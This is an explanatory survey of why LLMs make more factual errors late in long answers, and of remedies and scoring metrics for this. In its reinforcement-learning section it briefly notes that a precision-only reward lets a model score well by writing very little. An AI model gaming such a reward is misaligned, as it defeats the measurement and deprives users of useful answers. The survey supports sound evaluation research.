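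This result counts against the simplest version of facts exhaustion, in which a model makes false claims because it has no true ones left. LLaMA2-70B could have written more true claims than it normally did. It may get many facts right on only some attempts. Error propagation may also contribute, because each more accurate sentence gives the model a more accurate text to continue. Using the selection only in the first half of each biography, then comparing the second halves, would show whether it does.

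If facts exhaustion causes late errors, supplying the missing facts might reduce them. Spataru and colleagues used one example to show LLaMA2-70B how to query Atlas, a smaller model that searches documents. With one query per biography, precision was 43.93%, slightly lower than with none. With unlimited queries it rose to 54.42%, but the biographies averaged only 19 claims, and 54 of the 500 contained no claims. A looser version of the consistency rule reached 64.76% precision with 18 claims per biography.

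Missing facts may still have mattered despite these failures. LLaMA2-70B handled Atlas's mistakes badly and asked many unnecessary questions. Sometimes it finished a biography and then started inventing a paragraph about the questions themselves. In the biographies that improved most, it had asked a simple question about almost every fact.

### Rejecting false sentences during writing

A model can also go back when it seems to have made a mistake. *Correction with Backtracking Reduces Hallucination in Summarization* (2023) describes an early method for doing this in summaries. It treats a sharp drop in the next token's probability as a sign of a possible error, then returns to an earlier point and tries other wording. The reasoning is that the cause of an error often comes before the false word. For example, once a model has written "lives in", it has to name a place, even if the document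 doesn't mention one.

Li, Channing and colleagues (2026), in *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, apply a similar idea to whole sentences. Their method, SHARS, needs no outside sources. PaperNotes, a site with unofficial summaries of papers, describes these steps:

1. The model writes one sentence.
2. A detector splits it into claims and writes questions about each claim.
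3. The model answers each question several times, and the detector groups answers that mean the same thing.
4. If the answers to a claim's questions vary too much, the detector marks the claim as false.
5. If every claim passes, the sentence stays. If only some pass, the model writes a new sentence from those claims. If none pass, it rejects the sentence and tries another.
6. The process ends when the model finishes, reaches the length limit or has several sentences in a row rejected. If this last case happens at the very start, the model declines to answer.

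The detector measures variation by semantic entropy. If pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i,

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Suppose the detector samples ten answers to the question "When was Marta Velin born?" If all ten are 1902, H is 0. If five are 1902, three are 1905 and two are 1911, H is 1.03. H is also 0 when the model gives the same false answer every time, so the detector can't catch that error.

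PaperNotes gives these results for biographies by Qwen3-32B. Self-Endorse is an earlier method that also compares several answers from the same model.

| Method | Questions answered | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary writing | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% |
| Self-Endorse | 91.8% | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2% |
| SHARS, set for more information | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% |
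| SHARS, set for precision | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% |

Refusals explain only a small part of the gain at the first SHARS setting. Even if every additional refusal had replaced an average-length answer with no true claims, precision would have risen only from 52.4% to about 56%. At the stricter setting, refusals alone could have raised it to 63%. Answers also contained more supported claims, so SHARS didn't just shorten them. Its main drawback is that it takes roughly 10 to 50 times as much computation as ordinary generation.

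In a lay summary for the ICML conference, the researchers write that SHARS "successfully stops errors from snowballing". Their results don't establish this. SHARS checks every sentence, so late sentences would improve even if earlier errors had no effect on them. PaperNotes gives precision only for whole answers, not for early and late sentences separately.

A simple control would apply the same detector and rewriting only after the model had finished its answer. Both versions would lose the claims the detector rejects, but only in SHARS would the model have continued from the corrected text. If late sentences written under SHARS were more accurate before filtering than those in the control, that would be evidence of error propagation.

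One comparison provides weak evidence that a visible error has little effect. When SHARS rejects a sentence, it normally leaves it in the context for a while so that the model moves on to something else. Precision in this test was 69.4%, compared with 64.8% for a version that hid the rejected sentence and relied on random sampling to get a different one. If errors spread strongly, hiding the false sentence should have worked better. The usual version refused slightly more questions, but by the same worst-case reasoning, that explains less than 3 of the 4.6 points.

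When the researchers turned off rewriting, the order reversed, and the usual version scored 73.5% while the alternative scored 76.2%. But the alternative then answered only 40% of the questions, compared with 54% for the usual version, so it probably wrote about better-known people. In both tests the detector also checked the next sentence, which could hide some of the harm done by a visible error.

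### Saying only what the model is confident of

A model can consider uncertain facts in its thinking and leave them out of the visible answer. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to do this with a method they call calibration-aware generation. The model labels each step of its thinking as reliable or unreliable, then bases its answer mainly on the reliable steps.

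To make the training examples, the researchers collected thinking and answers from a model and used VeriScore to check the claims in each step against web search results. They labeled a step reliable if a large enough share of its claims had support. GPT-5 then revised the answers, removing or softening content from unreliable steps and adding nothing new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the revision raised precision from 67.79% to 79.80%. The model learned to produce both the labels and the revised answers without searching.

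Luo and colleagues report F1, a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims. If an answer has n claims, S of them supported, and K is the number expected for that kind of question, then

P = S ÷ n, R = min(S ÷ K, 1), F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

Averaged over five sets of questions, F1 rose from 67.49 to 73.05 for Qwen3-14B and from 61.51 to 71.79 for Llama 3.1 8B. Training the models instead to refuse whole questions lowered F1 to 44.21 and 24.17. Refusing a question discards every claim in the answer, and long answers usually contain some worth keeping.

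The visible answers from the three Qwen3 models became 56% to 63% shorter. Luo and colleagues say the answers remained as informative, but F1 can stay high even when many true claims are lost, because R stops rising once an answer has K supported claims. If K is 40, an answer with 60 true claims out of 100 scores 0.75. A shorter answer with 36 true claims out of 40 scores 0.90, although it has 24 fewer true claims.

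Most of the benefit seems to come from leaving things out. When Qwen3-14B learned to label its steps but kept its original answers, its average score was 68.0, hardly better than before training. When it learned from the revised answers without the labels, it scored 69.7. The researchers also switched some labels at random. Answers got longer when unreliable steps were marked as reliable, and shorter when reliable steps were marked as unreliable. The labels therefore affect how much the model writes, but this test did not measure accuracy.

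The method leaves false claims in the thinking, so they are still in the model's context when it writes the answer. The better scores show that false text in the context needn't end up in the answer if the model has learned to treat it as unreliable. They don't show whether claims about other things would have been more accurate without the false text.

Luo and colleagues added a second training stage for the smaller models, in which a larger trained model guided the smaller one, token by token, on text the smaller one wrote. Like DAgger, this trains a model to handle its own mistakes. It raised Qwen3-4B's score from 63.23 to 66.10. The gain could come from reduced exposure bias or from the larger model's better guidance.

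Retrieved documents improved biographies much more than calibration-aware training did. They raised the original Qwen3-8B's score from 39.90 to 84.40, whereas training without documents raised it to about 50. On Fava, a mixed set of questions, documents raised the score only from 71.21 to 73.16. Most errors in these biographies therefore seem to start with missing or poorly recalled facts, although documents would also prevent any later errors caused by the initial ones.

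Remedies that rely on a model's confidence are limited by how well that confidence separates true claims from false ones. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that signals such as token probability and entropy alone were no better than guessing at detecting false claims in long answers. SHARS's detector ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one about 73% of the time. Luo and colleagues' models had an advantage because they had learned from labels based on web searches.

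### Checking the draft with separate questions

Chain-of-verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a model check its finished draft. The model writes questions about the draft's claims, answers them and revises the draft. In the version that worked best, it answers each question, such as "Which medal did Marta Velin win?", without seeing the draft.

The method uses the same idea as the new-session check in the snowballing study. If a model can reject a false claim when asked about it separately, it may be able to correct its own draft. An improvement would be consistent with snowballing, but it could also happen because the model drops facts it can't recall twice.

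Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory*, retested the method with Llama 3.1. It raised precision but produced shorter answers with far fewer supported claims. The 70-billion-parameter model's F1 fell on three of four question sets, and the 8-billion-parameter model's fell on all four, from 63.1 to 44.1 on LongFact.

### Checking against outside sources during writing

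The same researchers built a system called Ewe, which checks sentences while the model is writing. It first retrieves passages about the question and stores them in a working memory that the model can use at every token. It pauses regularly to search for new passages, using the question and the latest sentence, and these replace the oldest ones in the memory. A fact-checking program also splits that sentence into claims and looks them up on Google. If it finds an error, Ewe adds the evidence to the memory, deletes the sentence and has the model write it again.

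These are the F1 scores for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Method | LongFact | Fava | AlpacaFact | Biographies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No outside sources | 64.3 | 52.0 | 63.8 | 37.1 |
| Chain-of-verification | 63.8 | 49.5 | 61.5 | 37.7 |
| Passages retrieved once, before writing | 72.7 | 56.8 | 66.0 | 43.8 |
| Ewe | 75.9 | 61.0 | 66.9 | 49.7 |

Retrieving passages once provides about three fifths of Ewe's gain. The rest comes from searching, checking and rewriting during writing. The comparison favors Ewe because its fact-checker uses models from VeriScore, which also calculates the scores. In a small human check, VeriScore's judgments matched people's about as well on Ewe's sentences as on those written with a single retrieval.

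In an additional test on 50 LongFact questions, Ewe deleted faulty sentences and had the model rewrite them without any evidence from the fact-checker. F1 was 73.0, slightly higher than the 72.5 for a single retrieval, and precision hardly changed (70.8% compared with 70.7%). With the fact-checker's passages in the memory, F1 was 74.8 and precision was 72.1%. Recall (R in the formula for F1) was 79.4%, compared with 75.6% for a single retrieval. The passages seem to have helped the model mainly by giving it more true things to write.

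Rewriting without evidence helped less than it should have if deleting errors were enough to make the text after them much better. This result supports missing knowledge as the source of the errors more clearly than it rules out propagation, because the model may have made the same mistakes again and continued from them as before.

SHARS also rewrites without outside evidence, yet its gains are large. This is probably because it keeps only the claims that pass the detector, and moves on when none do, rather than asking the model to repair a sentence from scratch. In addition, Ewe's model had retrieved passages from the start, so its remaining errors may have been harder to avoid.

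Telling the model which false statements to avoid sometimes led it to include them with a note that they might be inaccurate. With these instructions and all the evidence together, precision reached 78.1% but recall fell to 72.5%.

More frequent fact-checking gave better results. Error propagation would predict this, since an error caught early can affect less of the text, but frequent checks may also catch errors that occasional ones miss. Keeping many old passages in the memory lowered precision. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Macro Retrieval*, also start from the observation that answers are more accurate when the key information is close to the text being written, so they retrieve evidence during writing. In a long answer based on documents, accuracy could therefore fall with distance from the evidence, even if the model still has plenty of facts to use and has made no earlier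 errors.

### Training with rewards for accuracy

Reinforcement learning can make the model itself more accurate, so that it needs no checks while it writes. But if the reward measures only precision, the model can score well by writing very little.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses an all-or-nothing reward based on a check against retrieved documents. In long answers by Qwen3-4B, this reward cut the hallucination rate by 43.0%, compared with 29.1% for a reward based on VeriScore's graded scores. The trained models made almost as many correct claims as before and far fewer false ones.

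Luo and colleagues tested both rewards and found less consistent gains. The average F1 of Qwen3-4B fell slightly, from 60.60 to 59.73 with the all-or-nothing reward and 59.93 with the graded one. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 61.51 to about 68 with either reward. If Qwen3-4B had kept its correct claims and lost many false ones, its F1 should have risen. Luo and colleagues tested these rewards for comparison with their own method, and may not have found the best settings for them.

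*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training a model on questions that it answers correctly in some, but not all, of eight attempts. The researchers turned these into broader questions that need long answers. This training may help the model state facts that it knows but doesn't always recall. If the model knew nothing about a subject, it could at most learn to leave out claims about it.

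Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own text, so it could reduce exposure bias, but better average accuracy doesn't show that it has. Researchers could test this by inserting the same errors into the model's answers before and after training and comparing how much the accuracy of later claims drops.

### Which cause the results support

The clearest results suggest that missing or unreliable knowledge contributes to late errors. Giving Qwen3-8B retrieved documents more than doubled its score on biographies, and rewriting faulty sentences helped Ewe only slightly until the model also received the fact-checker's passages. Under the facts exhaustion explanation, models also use their best-known facts first. Early stopping shows that accuracy falls in the expected order, but not that the order of the facts causes the decline. SHARS and the choice among five sentences show that models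 can still have true facts available when they start making false claims, so "exhaustion" is too strong a word.

The best evidence that a remedy can stop earlier errors from causing later ones comes from the running-sum task, where thinking removed self-conditioning. But the model had all the facts it needed in that task, and none of these remedies gives comparable evidence that errors propagate in factual writing. Chain-of-verification relies on models being more accurate when the draft is not in their context, but its high precision could come from dropping uncertain claims.

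The other successful results are consistent with both explanations. Summarising a document in chunks and the intervention guided by a stronger model both change how the late text is written, so they could help whether or not errors propagate. SHARS, calibration-aware generation and reinforcement learning remove earlier false claims, but they also improve late claims directly. A test of propagation needs to correct only the early claims and let the model write the rest without help, and none of these methods does that.

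## Why tests with single answers miss these effects

Developers often measure factual accuracy with single-answer tests, such as OpenAI's SimpleQA, in which each question has one short answer. In 2023 Min and colleagues warned that such tests alone may be inadequate because they miss errors that arise later in an answer. Accuracy on short questions also may not carry over to long answers. Earlier studies had found that models with a search system stayed accurate on short questions about obscure subjects. But in Min and colleagues' own tests, biographies by PerplexityAI, which searched the web, were about half as precise for obscure people as for well-known ones. This comparison is only suggestive because the systems and tasks differed.

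### What a short question leaves out

The test writer chooses which facts a single-answer test covers, while a biography covers whichever facts the model includes. Even if a model's accuracy on each fact were the same in both settings, its average scores could be very different because they would cover different facts.

A single-answer test can make a model look more reliable than its long answers are, but it can also make it look much less reliable. GPT-5, tested without web access, is an extreme example of the latter. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a 40% rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA for the thinking version. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the error rate for GPT-5 models on LongFact can be as low as about 1% of claims. SimpleQA's questions are meant to be hard, while a model answering a LongFact prompt can keep to well-documented facts.

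Tests with single answers can also give a different impression of progress than tests with long answers. On SimpleQA, GPT-5's thinking version gave wrong answers 40% of the time, compared with 46% for its predecessor, o3. On LongFact and biography prompts, it made less than a fifth as many errors as o3.

Most test questions also ask about things that exist. If Marta Velin never won a medal, a normal test wouldn't ask which medal she won, but a model writing her biography might still say she won one. Some researchers ask about invented things to see whether models decline to answer. Fan and colleagues asked several models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and research papers and others about obscure real ones. The models declined more often when the work was invented and guessed more often when it was real but obscure. They also declined much more often in this test than in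 long answers.

A model can do well on short questions by declining to answer some of them, but this doesn't show that it would leave the same facts out of a biography. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly, slightly fewer than the older o4-mini's 24%. But it answered only 26% incorrectly, compared with 75% for o4-mini, because it declined about half the questions. When writing a biography, the model isn't asked about each fact separately, so it has to identify on its own which ones to leave out.

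A short question asked in a new session also gives the model no earlier answer to stay consistent with. In the snowballing study, models often rejected their own false claims when asked about them in a new session. A single-answer test would therefore credit a model with knowing that 13 doesn't divide 9677, even if the model says the opposite when defending a wrong answer. A model can also contradict itself when it has no wrong answer to defend, as GPT-4o did over the year of Nisar Ahmad Kakru's appointment. If a short question had happened to produce the right year, the test would have missed this contradiction.

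A single answer is either right or wrong, so these tests can't measure how many errors a long answer contains, whether errors become more common later in it, or whether one false claim leads to others.

### How scores for long answers can hide the same effects

Checking every claim in a long answer provides the data needed to study these effects, but researchers often reduce that data to one average. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) showed in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* that an important error can barely change this average.

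They had GPT-4o answer 6,733 queries, mostly in a paragraph each. They then had it falsify the most important piece of information in each answer while changing as little else as possible. For example, it changed Geronimo from a leader of the Apache, which is correct, to a leader of the Sioux. For questions with one correct answer, average precision fell only from 82.6% to 76.6%. These answers contained about 22 claims each, so the drop amounts to between one and two supported claims per answer.

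Wanner and colleagues also plotted cumulative precision, which is the precision of the first n claims. In the falsified answers, it started at around 60% and rose as n increased. Most of the later text came from the original answer, and its true details diluted the false one, so the rise doesn't mean that GPT-4o recovered from the error. If an answer starts with a false claim and every later claim is true, its cumulative precision is 50% after two claims, 90% after ten and 95% after twenty.

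Cumulative precision also responds slowly when accuracy falls late in an answer. If the error rate rises evenly from 5% to 20% over 40 claims, cumulative precision ends at 87.5%, although the last claim has only an 80% chance of being true. Anyone with the whole curve can work out the precision at each position. If Cₙ is the cumulative precision after n claims, and every answer has at least n claims, then

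precision of claim n = nCₙ − (n − 1)Cₙ₋₁

A reader who has only the final average can't do this.

Wanner and colleagues suggest scoring the most important claims separately. On questions with one correct answer, the share of answers with at least one unsupported important claim rose from 45% to 90% after the falsification. Separate scoring is much better at detecting a wrong main answer, but it could make late errors harder to see, because the main answer often comes first and the minor details later. It worked less well for open-ended requests such as biographies, where the share rose from 53% to 74%, because it is unclear which facts matter most.

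The F1 score that Luo and colleagues used can reward a model for adding less accurate claims. The designers of SAFE introduced it as F1@K, where K is the number of supported claims that an answer needs for full recall. For an answer with n claims, S of them supported, the formula simplifies as long as S is no more than K:

F1@K = 2S ÷ (n + K)

Until the answer has K supported claims, adding another claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true is more than half the current score. The score can't exceed 1, so any claim that is more likely to be true than false is worth adding.

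Suppose K is 40 and a model makes 20 claims, 19 of them true. Its score is 63.3%. It then adds 20 more claims, 12 of them true. Precision falls from 95% to 77.5% and the number of errors rises from one to nine, but the score increases to 77.5%. Once an answer has K supported claims, further claims raise the score only if they are more accurate than the answer's average so far.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a much stricter scoring rule for single questions. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level stated in the question. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% sure. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't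 know", which makes guessing the best strategy. If researchers applied the stricter rule, with t = 0.9, to each claim in a long answer, the 20 extra claims in the example would earn 12 points and lose 72.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on safety and other tests. For GPT-5's card, OpenAI tested models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A language model with web access checked the claims, and people agreed with its judgements 75% of the time. The first three columns come from a chart in the card, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The last column is an estimate of the number of errors per answer, calculated as ce/(1 − e), where c is the number of correct claims per answer and e is the share of claims that are wrong.

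| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Errors per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

The size of the improvement depends on the measure. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-5-main had a 26% lower error rate per claim, 38% fewer errors per answer, and 44% fewer answers with a major error. Errors per answer fell more than the error rate per claim because GPT-5-main made about 16% fewer claims.

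The share of answers with a major error leaves out minor errors, which the other measures include. On average, o3 made more than one error per answer, yet only 22% of its answers had a major one. The published figures don't show whether most of its errors were minor or were concentrated in a few bad answers, though the second would be more relevant to error propagation. The answers also averaged only seven to nine claims, so a decline in accuracy that takes dozens of claims to develop would hardly affect these figures.

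A model can improve much more by one measure of accuracy than by another. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer.

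If the 23% refers to a fall in the error rate, an example shows how this could happen. Suppose the older model makes 10 independent claims per answer, each with a 10% chance of being false. About 65% of its answers contain an error. If the newer model lowers that chance to 7.7% but makes 12.5 claims on average, about 63% of its answers contain an error. The average number of errors per answer falls only from 1 to 0.96, while the number of true claims rises from 9 to about 11.5. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the reader wanted the extra detail.

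Figures from different system cards are hard to compare, even for the same model. In OpenAI's original card, GPT-5-thinking had an error rate of 4.5% per claim and a major error in 4.8% of answers. The trade site Aigazine reports that in the later card for GPT-5.2, the same model's figures were 1.1% and 7.3%. The share of answers with a major error rose even though the error rate per claim fell. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counted claims. For instance, splitting answers into more claims can lower the error rate per claim without making any answer more accurate.

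More recent cards contain less information about individual claims. In its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured whether an answer contained any error and whether it repeated the error a user had flagged, but gave no error rate per claim. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used the same two measures and found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The share of answers with any error becomes less useful as answers get longer, because nearly all of them contain at least one. In the earlier 40-claim example, the higher error rate raises the average number of errors from two to five, but the share of answers with an error only from 87% to 99.5%. Checking for the flagged error, much like a single-answer test, covers one known mistake and doesn't count new ones. The choice of conversations may also favour newer models. Since earlier models had already failed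 on these prompts, even an unchanged model might avoid some of the flagged errors on a second attempt.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI doesn't always properly explain in the Astra card how it ran its evaluations. Without those details, outsiders can't recalculate the results with another measure.

Fan and colleagues tested models from several developers in the same way. Their test contains 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and coding, but they used only 500 for each model to limit costs. Another language model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. In law, research and medicine, they counted a claim as false if its cited source didn't exist or didn't support it. For coding, they counted whole answers that contained an invented package, function or installation command. Their headline averages combine these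 two kinds of rate, but the table shows them separately.

| Model | False claims, average for law, research and medicine | Coding answers with an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.5% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.0% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking and web search | 45.7% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.6% | 29.0% |

With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower average error rate than GPT-5.2 (30.2% compared with 38.2%), but GPT-5.2 made errors in about half as many coding answers. The error rates for claims are high partly because the questions concern obscure details and a true claim with a bad citation counts as false. Fan and colleagues checked at most five claims from each answer to make models comparable. This stops a model from improving its score by writing less, but it also prevents the results from showing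 how many errors a whole answer contains.

### What a revealing report would contain

The table below shows three invented models that write answers of 40 claims. All have 90% precision, or an average of four errors per answer. Model A has a 10% error rate throughout. Model B's error rate rises evenly from 2% to 18% over the answer. Model C has a 2% error rate on half of its subjects and an 18% rate on the other half. Within each answer, no error affects any other claim.

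| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error rate in claims 1–10 | 10% | 3.8% | 10% |
| Error rate in claims 31–40 | 10% | 16.2% | 10% |
| Answers with no errors | 1.5% | 1.4% | 22.3% |
| Error rate after a true claim | 10% | 10% | 9.3% |
| Error rate after a false claim | 10% | 12.4% | 16.4% |

Only the error rates by position distinguish Model B clearly from Model A. A useful report would give these rates separately for long answers and state how many answers reach each position. Fan and colleagues similarly measured error rates by turn in a conversation. Error rates rose in later turns when models had to cite sources, and 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in the first turn reappeared later. In coding, error rates fell, which the researchers attribute to the requests becoming narrower. A report should therefore count repeated errors separately from new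 ones and describe how the requests change.

Model C stands out because many of its answers contain no errors. The average of four errors per answer doesn't show this, so a report should also show how many answers have no errors, one error, two errors and so on.

Comparisons between models also need answers of similar length. OpenAI adjusts for length on HealthBench, a test that awards points when answers to health questions meet set criteria. Before the adjustment, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 with answers averaging 4,222 characters, and GPT-5 scored 63.1 with answers averaging 2,904. OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, which puts GPT-5 ahead by 57.7 to 50.9. For factual errors, requesting answers at several fixed lengths from each model, as Zhao and colleagues did with GPT-4o, would be more informative. Their verifier costs about $0.07 per answer, so checking all 323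 of their subjects at five lengths would cost a little over $110 per model.

Comparing the error rates after true and false claims would show whether errors occur together, but not whether one error causes another. Model C has the largest gap between the two rates even though none of its errors causes another. The report should therefore compare several answers about the same subject. It should also leave out pairs of claims from the same sentence, since they may share one mistake.
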